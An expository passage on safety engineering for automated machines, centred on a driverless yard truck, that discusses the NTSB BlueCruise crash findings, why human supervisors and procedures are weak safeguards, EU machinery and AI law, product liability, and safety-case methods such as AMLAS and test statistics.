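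In Philadelphia, a photograph from the same kind of camera shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When the NTSB had a stand-in driver look at a phone held there in the same model of car, the software recorded him as watching the road. The NTSB also estimated the real driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit.

Both drivers behaved badly, and the NTSB names their failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. The crashes matter to designers because the car relied so heavily on the drivers. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid false braking for signs and bridges. The emergency brake could still activate in principle, but only at the highest of six confidence levels. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to reach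 that level for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

The driver was therefore the only safeguard likely to work against this hazard. The owner's manual contains general warnings but doesn't mention that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. As in the Tempe crash, engineers had restricted braking to prevent false alarms and relied on a person to brake when the system didn't.

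The Philadelphia car first recorded the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away and with a confidence of zero. The software requested a warning to the driver in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for even a sober driver with both hands on the wheel to respond to it.

Ford also let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking after starting the car and keep using BlueCruise, though neither driver had done so. The feature that ties cruising speed to the speed limit was optional, and even when on, it allowed up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB said that expecting drivers to understand the system's limits while judging the risks of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy". It recommended that Ford require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is in use and limit speeding more tightly.

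Ford's software allows hands-free driving only on highways that the company has mapped and approved, so this part of the design doesn't depend on drivers remembering where it is permitted.

The two crashes show how drivers fail in this role, but not how often. Investigators don't hear about the trips on which a driver looked up and braked in time, and the NTSB found that crash reporting was also incomplete. Experiments suggest that this kind of failure is ordinary.

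### Watching for something that almost never happens

The NTSB summarises decades of research in several industries that found people poorly suited to monitoring automation, partly because they are bad at spotting what they don't expect. In an experiment by Wolfe and others (2019), half of the short road videos contained a hazard, and viewers needed less than half a second of footage to judge 80% of the videos correctly. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

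A supervisor in the depot would have more than a fraction of a second to look, so 57% is not a forecast. But hazards that need the supervisor to act would be even rarer, at one encounter in 1,000, because the truck brakes by itself in the other 999. At 20 encounters a day, the supervisor would watch the truck brake correctly for an average of 50 working days before its first miss.

People learn to trust a machine like that by using it. The NTSB cites research comparing two versions of a carmaker's system. Drivers did more unrelated tasks with the later version, which could steer for longer without interruption. In a survey of owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating them as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. In another study, some drivers saw the hazard ahead but crashed because they expected the car to deal with it.

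A better detector can therefore reduce unprotected encounters by less than it reduces misses. Suppose the depot buys a detector that misses one encounter in 10,000, a tenth of the old rate, and keeps its supervisor, who used to catch nine misses in ten. If the supervisor still caught that share, unprotected encounters would fall from 0.6 a year to 0.06. But misses now come once in 500 working days, so the supervisor has even less reason to pay attention. If the catch rate drops to one in two, there will be 0.3 unprotected encounters a year, half the original number.

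Partial automation may not have made cars safer overall either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared crash rates for vehicles from two manufacturers. All the vehicles had crash avoidance features such as automatic braking, and some also had partial automation. Those with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The vehicles were models from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

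### How long a person takes

Even an attentive person needs time to see a danger, recognise it and act. In a driving simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), hazards appeared just after drivers looked back at the road from a task inside the car, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. Someone who has handed the driving over to software may take longer than these people, who were driving the car themselves.

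A second or two matters a great deal at high speed. The NTSB calculated that a car that starts braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) from a stationary vehicle can stop in time from 62 mph. From 74 mph it would still hit the vehicle, but at about 39 mph, which cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from around 76% to less than 1%. If the car only sounds a warning at the same point and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a car going 74 mph travels 50 metres before the driver brakes, so it hits the vehicle at full speed.

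The yard truck could travel at up to 37 km/h when software starts the braking. If a person has to press the brake instead, the designer must add that person's reaction time to the half-second delay in the stopping formula. A reaction time of 2.5 seconds is assumed here, slightly longer than the slower average in the simulator, because some people take longer than average.

| Who starts the braking | Total delay | Highest safe speed |
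|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5 seconds | 37 km/h |
| An attentive person on board | 3 seconds | 21 km/h |
| A remote supervisor who needs 10 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 8 km/h |

At 37 km/h, the truck covers about 26 metres in 2.5 seconds, more than its detection range of 25 metres. A safety driver could therefore protect people only if the truck drove much more slowly or the driver could see much further than the detector.

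### What a remote supervisor can and cannot do

A remote supervisor has less time and less information than a driver in the cab. To stop the truck from 37 km/h, the supervisor would have to notice a person about 128 metres ahead. At that distance, someone in dark clothes may be a few pixels tall on the screen. The video link adds delay, and the supervisor can't hear a shout.

Companies usually want one supervisor to look after several machines, because having one for each machine would not reduce the number of staff. Suppose the depot has five trucks like this one and the supervisor watches one screen at a time. Four out of five misses will happen on a truck that nobody is watching. Even if the supervisor reacts perfectly to everything on the screen, each truck will still have 4.8 unprotected encounters a year. An alarm could switch the screen to the right truck, but the detector can't trigger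 an alarm for a person it has missed.

Remote supervisors are much more useful when the machine has already stopped. If the truck stops for a flapping tarpaulin and waits, the supervisor can take a minute to study the picture before letting it continue. A slow answer then only delays the truck, but a wrong one is still dangerous, so the truck should set off at a crawl with its scanner active.

The depot also should not use the supervisor as a reason to drop another safeguard. If a manager lets the truck go faster because somebody is watching, adding the supervisor has made the yard more dangerous.

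### The gate that someone leaves open

Even a fence relies on people to keep its gate shut. The figure of 0.012 unprotected encounters a year for the fenced yard assumes that they always do. If someone props the gate open on 2% of working days, or six days a year, perhaps because deliveries are running late, and the usual foot traffic returns on those days, there will be 120 encounters. Of these, 0.12 will be unprotected, which is ten times the figure for a whole year with the gate kept shut.

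A sign saying "keep this gate closed" might cut the share of days the gate is left open to 1%, and stricter discipline might halve it again. An interlock that stops the truck whenever the gate is open does far better. If it failed on one in 1,000 of the days when the gate was open, the open gate would add only 0.00012 unprotected encounters a year. The table compares the options under the assumptions already made.

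| Arrangement | Unprotected encounters a year |
|---|---|
| Shared yard, no procedures | 6 |
| Shared yard, training that halves them | 3 |
| Shared yard, supervisor who catches nine in ten | 0.6 |
| Fence, gate open on 2% of days | 0.13 |
| Fence, gate interlocked | 0.012 |
| Fence, gate interlocked, supervisor who catches nine in ten | 0.0012 |

The last row shows that a supervisor is worth having when there is also a fence. Catching nine in ten failures makes the same proportional difference with or without the fence, but with it the truck almost meets its target. A laser scanner would do more and is not prone to lapses of attention, but a depot that already employs a supervisor could reasonably use both.

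### The case for procedures

People can avoid hazards that automation misses, so a good designer does not always remove them from a system. In both BlueCruise crashes, the human drivers ahead of the Ford saw the stationary cars in time, but the Ford's sensors, with the same road in front of them, didn't respond in time. In San Antonio, a woman whose car had no cruise control changed lanes quickly and drove on. In Philadelphia, another driver swerved round the two stopped cars, though she then lost control and hit the barriers.

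People are good at handling situations that nobody planned for. A dock worker who sees a colleague collapse near the truck's route will wave, shout, run for the stop button, and try something else if that fails. An interlock can't do this because it responds only to what its designer foresaw. Hazard analysis always misses some dangerous scenarios, and an alert person with a stop button may be the only safeguard against them. That is a good reason to fit the button, but not to rely on it for hazards the analysis has identified.

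Protective devices also introduce new failures. When a fitter walks in through an interlocked gate, the truck stops. If a colleague passing by then closes the gate, the interlock resets and the truck drives off with the fitter still inside. The usual remedy is to require a separate restart from a place where the whole area is visible, but this depends on someone looking before pressing the button. Ford's driver camera, which replaced the cruder check of whether the driver was touching the wheel, also had a weakness: a phone in the right place defeated it.

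New devices do bring new failures, but people often apply this argument too broadly. A designer can analyse the gate's restart problem in an afternoon and test the remedy the next day. Finding out how often tired people forget a rule takes much longer, and the rate changes when the staff change.

Relying on procedures is hardest to avoid during maintenance. Somebody has to clean the lenses, check the scanner's protective field, measure the brakes and kneel beside the wheels, often with some of the safeguards switched off. These jobs need rules about who may enter, who confirms beforehand that the truck can't move, and who checks afterwards that everything is back in place.

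Good equipment can make such rules easy to follow. Suppose the truck drives only while a certain key is in its control panel, and the same key is the only one that opens the maintenance gate. To get in, a fitter has to remove the key from the panel, which stops the truck. A fitter who forgets to do this can't open the gate. The arrangement still depends partly on procedure, because the fitter has to keep the key while working and not hand it to a colleague.

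Procedures can also start immediately, so the depot can use them during the four months it takes to build the fence. Walking pace, marked crossings and a person on board with a brake pedal are sensible temporary measures, provided that somebody has written down when they end. If the depot can offer only training in the meantime, it should keep the truck parked until the fence is finished.

### When a procedure may be counted

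A depot should have as many useful procedures as people will follow. The standard for counting a procedure in the safety calculation should be stricter, because counting it may mean leaving out a guard or a brake. Four tests help decide whether to count a procedure, and one that fails any of them should get no credit, even if it is useful in practice.

There must be enough time for the person to notice, understand and act, and then for the machine to stop. The designer should use the response time that nearly everyone can achieve, measured in the conditions of the job, not the average for fresh volunteers. The supervisor watching for missed pedestrians does not have enough time at any speed above 8 km/h. The fitter with the key has plenty, because the truck waits for as long as the job takes.

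The person who must act needs a noticeable cue that still works when the detector has failed. A locked gate is a good cue. A video feed is a poor one, because a person the truck has failed to detect looks the same on screen as one it has detected, until the truck should have started braking. Frequent false alarms also make a cue less effective, since people learn to wait and see whether the alarm is real.

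**Practice.** People perform poorly at a task that comes up once in 50 working days. Rereading the instructions doesn't help much, because the hard part is recognising when to press stop. The depot can insert unannounced recordings of people the truck failed to detect into the supervisor's video, and check whether the supervisor presses stop. One drill a day takes 40 seconds of the truck's time and lets the supervisor see these scenes more often, which should also help them stay alert.

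The claim that the supervisor catches nine misses in ten needs evidence, as any claim about a safeguard does. If the true catch rate were 90%, the chance of a perfect score in n independent drills would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29 drills. The depot therefore needs 29 successes in a row to support the claim with 95% confidence. Daily drills would take six weeks or less, while waiting for 29 real misses, at 6 a year, would take almost five years and could kill someone.

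If the supervisor catches 28 out of 30, the score is 93%, but at the same level of confidence it supports a claim of only about 80%. To claim 99%, the depot would need 299 successes without a failure. The drills also have to reproduce real conditions, such as crouching workers, low sun and the last hour of a night shift. Every supervisor has to take part, because the keenest supervisor's results are weak evidence of how the others would perform. The depot should measure again whenever it changes the screens, the shifts or the number of trucks that each supervisor watches.

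## Checking the design against the law

EU machinery law sets nearly the same order of preference as ISO and makes it binding. Under that law, a supervisor cannot substitute for a brake or a fence that the yard truck's design should have included, even after passing 299 drills in a row. American courts often reach a similar result after an injury by asking whether a safer design was available.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

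The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive with the same order of preference. The manufacturer must apply three principles "in the order given":

1. Eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks through inherently safe design.
2. Take protective measures against the risks that remain.
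3. Tell users which risks are left because those measures fall short, and what training or protective equipment they need.

A sign may therefore lawfully supplement the first two steps but not replace them. The order has no exception for cost, although the regulation recognizes that the state of the art may prevent a manufacturer from fully meeting every requirement.

The regulation excludes vehicles that fall under the EU's approval rules for road vehicles. Assuming the yard truck is built only for private sites, it counts as machinery, and it must meet extra requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery". It must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are necessary. Relying on the present truck's detector alone isn't justified, even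 though it might meet the wording of these requirements, because the risk assessment shows 6 unprotected encounters a year against a target of 0.001.

Under another clause, errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer might argue that a detector that misses a crouching worker contains no error because it works as built. Nobody has to settle that argument if a separate scanner stops the truck anyway.

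The regulation also allows a remote supervisor only to stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may do these things only when they can see the truck's movement and working area and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this rule would block even a remote stop when the video link fails, so the truck should stop by itself when it loses the link. The control system must perform the safety functions on its own even when a supervisor is giving orders, so a manufacturer can't rely on the supervisor to keep the truck from hitting people. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and watching for one missed pedestrian in 50 working days fits that description.

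Buyers have duties too. EU workplace law requires employers to avoid risks where they can and to put collective protection, such as a fence, ahead of individual protection, such as a vest. A buyer who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine also takes on the manufacturer's duties. For example, the depot might install software that makes the truck drive faster, a change the manufacturer had not planned for. If the higher risk requires a new scanner and changes to the safety controls, the depot would have to assess the modified truck and declare that it complies.

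### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act sets a similar order of preference for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training.

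Article 9(5) applies this order to the design of the AI system, while the Machinery Regulation applies it to the whole machine. A team that applied Article 9(5) to the person detector alone would probably start by collecting more training images. Under the Machinery Regulation, the same team has to start with the hazard of a heavy truck moving where people walk.

Until July 2026, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation were both due to apply directly to machines with high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, stopped the AI Act's technical requirements from applying directly to machinery. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.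 The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

| Date | What applies to a new yard truck |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its order of preference |
| By 2 August 2028 | Added requirements for high-risk AI, covering matters such as training data, record-keeping and incident reporting |

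The stated aim was to avoid duplicate rules, so that a manufacturer would not have to assess an AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. EUROGIP says the change reorganises the obligations without eliminating them, but that the result depends on what the delegated act contains.

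Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the change leaves workers in a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. They have a point, because the Act builds its checks into the existing assessment of products directly subject to its requirements.

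But their description of the gap needs some correction. The AI Act's requirements for such products were not due to apply until August 2027, so in July 2026 people who work with machines lost no protection that was already in force. The Omnibus also postponed the same requirements to August 2028 for other products, such as lifts and toys. Machinery differs from these products because its new requirements don't exist yet. If the Commission is late, the AI rules will start to apply to lifts but not to driverless trucks, and if it writes a weak act, that difference will be permanent.

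In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements fully bind manufacturers once they apply. Manufacturers may also follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, which are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to show compliance. Authorities will presume that a machine meeting these standards satisfies the corresponding machinery requirements. This may not help much at first, because the Omnibus cites delays in preparing the standards. Ståhl and Romani add that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

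### Who has to assess a learned detector

For most machines, manufacturers assess their own designs and sign a declaration. Certain listed products need an independent assessor, called a notified body. The list includes systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The Machinery Regulation does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers the yard truck's detector, which stopped learning before delivery.

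| The person detector | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Self-evolving, whether sold separately or built into the truck | Always a notified body |
| Not self-evolving, sold separately as a protective device | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| Not self-evolving, developed and built in by the truck's manufacturer | Probably the manufacturer alone |

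EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were available yet under the Machinery Regulation, so a separately sold learned detector will probably need assessment by a notified body for now. The last row follows from a plain reading of the list, which includes devices for detecting people but not driverless trucks. Oddly, the same frozen network could need outside assessment if the truck's manufacturer bought it but not if the manufacturer trained it.

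The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that "self-evolving" refers to what a system can do, not just to when it learns. On this view, even a model trained before delivery may be covered if it shows adaptive behaviour in operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from a broad reading.

The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, and a frozen detector has no intended evolution. The purpose of outside assessment supports a broader reading. A frozen detector is easier to test than one that keeps changing, but its misses are still hard to predict, and its manufacturer has an obvious interest in finding few of them. The narrow reading fits the text better, but it would leave out frozen models, which most machines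 are likely to use. A court or official guidance could still settle the question either way.

The answer also affects which AI requirements apply. The UK government's memorandum on the Omnibus, in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), explains that AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine is on the list for third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or would endanger health and safety if it failed. The government expects relatively few current machines to qualify. If the truck's built-in detector isn't self-evolving, the delegated act might therefore never apply to it, which would matter more than the two-year wait.

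The forklift in the unions' example raises the same problem. The Machinery Regulation requires records of safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, but only for machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic. Those records are for national authorities checking compliance, so the rule gives a driver or safety representative no right to see them.

A manufacturer can avoid much of the uncertainty by not relying on the learned model for protection. If a fence, an interlocked gate and a conventional scanner keep people safe, and the cameras only help the truck line up with trailers, then machine learning no longer ensures a safety function. Renaming the detector "driver assistance" would not have the same effect, because under the Omnibus an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if it is also there for convenience.

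Until the phrase has a settled meaning, a manufacturer that keeps the detector as a safeguard would be wise to get a notified body's written opinion before finalizing the design. An unnecessary assessment costs less than withdrawing trucks that were sold without a required one.

### Warnings and safer designs in court

The Machinery Regulation applies before a sale. Product liability law, which in the United States is mostly state law, decides who pays after an injury. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, an influential summary of that law, defines a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A warning that leaves much of a risk in place is not enough if the manufacturer could reasonably have designed the risk out.

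The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label on the tyre warning against this, and the tyre exploded. The manufacturer argued that the warning made the tyre safe. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence that a different design for the tyre's inner edge would have been safer and that competitors already used that design.

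Courts commonly decide whether an alternative design was reasonable by weighing the likelihood and severity of injury against the alternative's cost and its effect on how well the product works. The injured person usually has to show that the alternative was feasible when the product was sold. California law is more favourable to claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a high-lift loader, the state's supreme court held that once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

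For the yard truck, the obvious alternative is the laser scanner, assumed here to cost $20,000 over a ten-year life. In the shared yard, with a 5% common cause, it would cut unprotected encounters from 6 a year to 0.3, or by 57 over ten years. That is about $350 for each unprotected encounter avoided. A court would also consider that the truck would have to slow to about 20 km/h, making a typical job 8% longer. A jury would probably still not accept a "keep clear" sticker in place of the scanner.

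The fence is a weaker basis for a claim against the manufacturer, which sold the truck but doesn't own the yard. The manufacturer could reply that it told the depot to build a fence. That reply would be stronger if the truck could not drive without a signal that the gate was closed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the injured person doesn't have to propose an alternative design. According to the directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

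Under the directive, a judge can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety records, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A manufacturer that put up signs where the Machinery Regulation required a protective device could therefore start the case with its product presumed defective, though it can try to rebut the presumption.

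### Falling back on a human driver

Public roads have separate rules. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without the driver having to watch the road. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the signal, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. The system must keep driving safely until the manoeuvre begins.

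The regulation therefore allows a human fallback but doesn't let safety depend on it. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, relies on the driver, who stays responsible and has to keep watching. BlueCruise relies on its drivers in a similar way, and the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia showed how that can fail.

UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft takes the same approach as Regulation No. 157 when a person fails to take over. Adoption at the UN doesn't make such a rule binding everywhere at once, so a car designer has to check whether and when it applies in each market. None of these rules covers the yard truck while it stays on private ground, but a ten-second wait would be far too long there, because the truck covers 103 metres in that time at 37 km/h.

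### What the yard truck's documents must show

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to compile a technical file before selling the truck and keep it for at least ten years. The file must document the risk assessment, the protective measures for each applicable requirement, and the risks that remain. The Regulation doesn't explicitly require the file to list rejected designs, but a manufacturer that recorded only its final choices would struggle to show that it had considered its options in the required order.

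| Document | What it should show for the yard truck |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whether separate footpaths and a fence could remove most encounters, and the reasons for any option rejected |
| Drawings and circuit diagrams | Where the gates are, and how the interlock and scanner stop the truck without the learned detector |
| Calculations and test reports | Stopping distances at each permitted speed, and missed approaches by condition |
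| Description of the learned system | How the manufacturer trained and tested the detector, and its known limits, such as crouching workers and low sun |
| Instructions for use | The area where the truck may travel, the remaining risks, and the training they call for |

The entry for a worker crouching at a trailer might read as follows. Separation can't remove the hazard entirely because fitters sometimes have to work there, so a key interlock holds the truck while the maintenance gate is open. The remaining risk is that a fitter hands the key to a colleague, so the instructions forbid this and the training covers it. An entry that goes straight from "worker may crouch near trailer" to "staff must wear vests and stay alert" skips two legally required steps.

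"Too expensive" is a weak reason for rejecting a fence, especially without a figure. A better entry in the risk assessment would give the cost of the fence, the number of encounters it would prevent, and what the manufacturer provided instead. If the assessment is dated after the truck was finished, somebody probably wrote it to justify a design that was already settled.

The depot won't automatically see most of this. The regulation gives national authorities access to the technical file, while the buyer receives the instructions and the declaration of conformity. A careful buyer should make access to the risk assessment and the detector's test results a condition of the purchase. The buyer should also read the instructions closely before signing, since their warnings should list the risks the design left unsolved. If staff are warned to keep out of the truck's path when the sun is low,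 the buyer should ask what stops the truck when someone is in its path.

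## Building and judging the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone who didn't design the machine should be able to check the argument. Without one, a buyer who has the yard truck's risk assessment, drawings and test reports still has to work out whether they show that the truck is safe. The nuclear and railway industries relied on safety cases long before machine learning.

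### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence in the templates they wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A claim is an assertion about the machine, such as "in this depot, the truck collides with a person at most once in 1,000 truck-years". Evidence is factual material, such as a test log or a drawing of the fence. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. An assumption is a claim taken as true without justification.

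The claim "the truck is safe" is too vague for any test to support directly. Whoever writes the safety case splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and must justify every split. For example, splitting "the truck stops for people" into "the detector finds them" and "the brakes work" omits the case where someone steps out from behind a trailer too late for the truck to stop, even if the detector and brakes both work.

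Bloomfield and colleagues also write the reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters, into the case. They distinguish two kinds. Suppose the claim is that people enter the fenced area at most 12 times a year, and the evidence is the gate's log. Video of 40 people inside would be a rebutting defeater, because it shows the claim is false. A gap in the fence would be an undercutting defeater. The claim might still be true, but the log would no longer support it because it doesn't record people who use the gap.

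The yard truck's speed limit also has an undercutting defeater. A scanner with a 10-metre protective field allows 20 km/h only if a person is standing still and the tarmac is dry. If the person is walking towards the truck and the tarmac is wet, the same stopping formula gives 12 km/h. The designer could try to show that this combination never occurs in the fenced area, but lowering the limit is easier and adds 36 seconds, or about 10%, to a typical job.

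### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) produces a safety case for a learned component while developers are building the component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using a car's stop-sign detector as an example.

| Stage | What the team has to justify | Stop-sign example |
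|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the component must do, in which machine and surroundings | Detect any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets that capture this need | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Remove German signs that British roads don't have; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
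| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method | Log each decision; pick the best trade-off between misses and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Performance on data the developers never used | Test hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | Performance in the real machine, over its whole life | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer |

The fifth stage has to be independent of the developers, and its test data should include difficult cases more often than ordinary driving does. The sixth stage catches losses in performance after the model has passed. In the example, the car's computer needs lighter software that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the model may perform worse than it did in the laboratory.

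The stop-sign example is weakest at the second stage. A detector could find signs in 95% of images and still miss one sign in 20 for the whole approach. Mean average precision, a score that combines misses, false alarms and how well the boxes fit, is even further from what the car needs. The example also permits a false sign in up to 1% of images. At 30 images a second, that is about one every three seconds, unless later software filters them out. Paterson and colleagues require the team to justify such targets and list precise safety metrics among the open questions. For the yard truck, the target should be a miss rate for whole approaches.

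AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirements it is given for the component are right. Suppose the designer accepts a detector that misses one person in 1,000 because a fence will keep most people away. If the depot never builds the fence, the truck would be dangerous even if the detector's safety case were flawless. Paterson and colleagues therefore say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the whole system, such as ISO 21448. An independent team has applied AMLAS to pedestrian braking, and a team that included one of AMLAS's developers has applied it to wildfire alerts. This shows that the method is usable, but it is still unknown whether it leads to safer machines.

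### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole machine. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but does not set an acceptable level of risk. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of standards that set objectives without prescribing how to meet them. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and has manufacturers define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case's claims still hold once the machine is in use.

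ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on AI components in road vehicles. It covers setting safety requirements for a component, managing its data, testing it, arguing that it is safe enough, and monitoring it in service. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

Both were written mainly for road vehicles, and the yard truck's manufacturer is not required to follow either, but the safety performance indicators are still worth using.

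### Eighteen million encounters

Testing the detector until it has proved itself sounds like the simplest way to support the top claim. If the detector misses a share p of people, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If a detector's miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters falls to 5% when n·p is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than p, a tester therefore needs about 3/p encounters without a miss. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the shared yard, with no other safeguard, the detector may miss at most one encounter in 6 million, so the test would take 18 million encounters, or 3,000 years for one truck.

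A fleet of 1,000 trucks could finish the test in three years, but the people in the yards would be the test subjects. If the detector missed a person in one of every 1,000 encounters, it would fail to detect someone 18,000 times during the test. Even one miss would raise the required number of encounters to about 28 million.

The encounters have to be independent too. Repeated encounters with a worker who crosses the same spot every morning in the same vest add much less information than encounters with different people. Retraining produces a new detector, so much of the old evidence no longer applies. A company that released new software every three months would have to collect 18 million encounters between releases.

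The safety case must therefore rest on safeguards other than the AI's perception. If these are a fence, an interlocked gate and a scanner wired to the brakes, the claim made for each is narrow enough to test.

| Claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| People encounter the moving truck at most 12 times a year | Site drawings, gate log, camera counts, interlock tests | A gap in the fence |
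| The detector misses at most one in 1,000 of them | 3,000 independent approaches without a miss | Fitters kneel more often than the people in the test |
| At most 5% of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner | 59 detector misses in a row in which the scanner stopped the truck | Fog, or trailers parked inside the fence |
| The scanner misses at most one in 100 of the rest | 299 approaches without a miss, and braking tests on wet tarmac | Someone lying below the scanner's beam |
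| The truck stays in its area, below 12 km/h and in adequate visibility | Attempts to make it exceed each limit | A software update that changes a limit |

Together, these figures give 0.0007 unprotected encounters a year, against the target of 0.001. The scanner claim is much weaker than the one in 10,000 assumed earlier, but the difference hardly matters behind a fence. A team that stages 100 approaches a day could test the detector in six weeks. To have a good chance of passing, the detector has to be much better than the claim. One that misses one person in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing, while one that misses one in 10,000 has about a 75% chance.

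The common-cause claim is the hardest to support, and an assessor should spend the most time on it. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, collecting 59 natural misses would take about 59,000 approaches. The team can collect them faster by staging conditions known to defeat the detector, but the staged mix of conditions may differ from the real one. The margin for error is also small, because the design no longer meets the target if the common-cause share is above about 7%.

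Confidence in the total can be lower than confidence in the individual claims. If the case supports each of the four numerical claims with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. A careful designer would aim for a total well below the target, and might mount a second scanner on a mast to achieve it.

### What simulation can contribute

A simulator could run 18 million approaches without endangering anyone, which would give a precise estimate of how often the detector misses simulated people. The rate in a real yard may be very different, because the simulation contains only the people, weather and objects that somebody thought to program, and its images may be easier or harder for the detector than real ones.

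Simulation is more useful for finding failures. Engineers can lower the sun one degree at a time until the detector starts to miss people, then repeat the test at that angle in the yard. They can simulate events too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out in front of the truck. They can also delete people from the detector's output and check that the rest of the truck responds correctly. After each software update, they can replay old recordings to check whether the new version misses people the previous one found.

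Paterson and colleagues suggest using simulation to check the requirements as well. The team simulates a component that just meets its targets and sees whether the machine stays safe. This could expose the flaw in the stop-sign example if the team concentrates the permitted misses on a few signs instead of spreading them evenly.

Before relying on a simulator, the team should recreate a few hundred real approaches in it and check whether the detector first finds each person at the same distance as in reality. If the distances differ in rain, the team shouldn't count simulated results for rain. They should be especially careful if the simulator also produced some of the training images, because the detector may have learned what simulated people look like. Simulated successes are weak evidence until real tests support them, but any simulated miss is worth investigating.

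### Finding the procedures hidden in a case

A safety case can list many technical safeguards and still depend on somebody paying attention. The quickest way to check is to recalculate the risk without any measure that needs a person to act. In the shared yard with training and a supervisor, the calculated rate of unprotected encounters rises from 0.3 to 6 a year. In the fenced yard with an interlock and scanner, it stays about the same.

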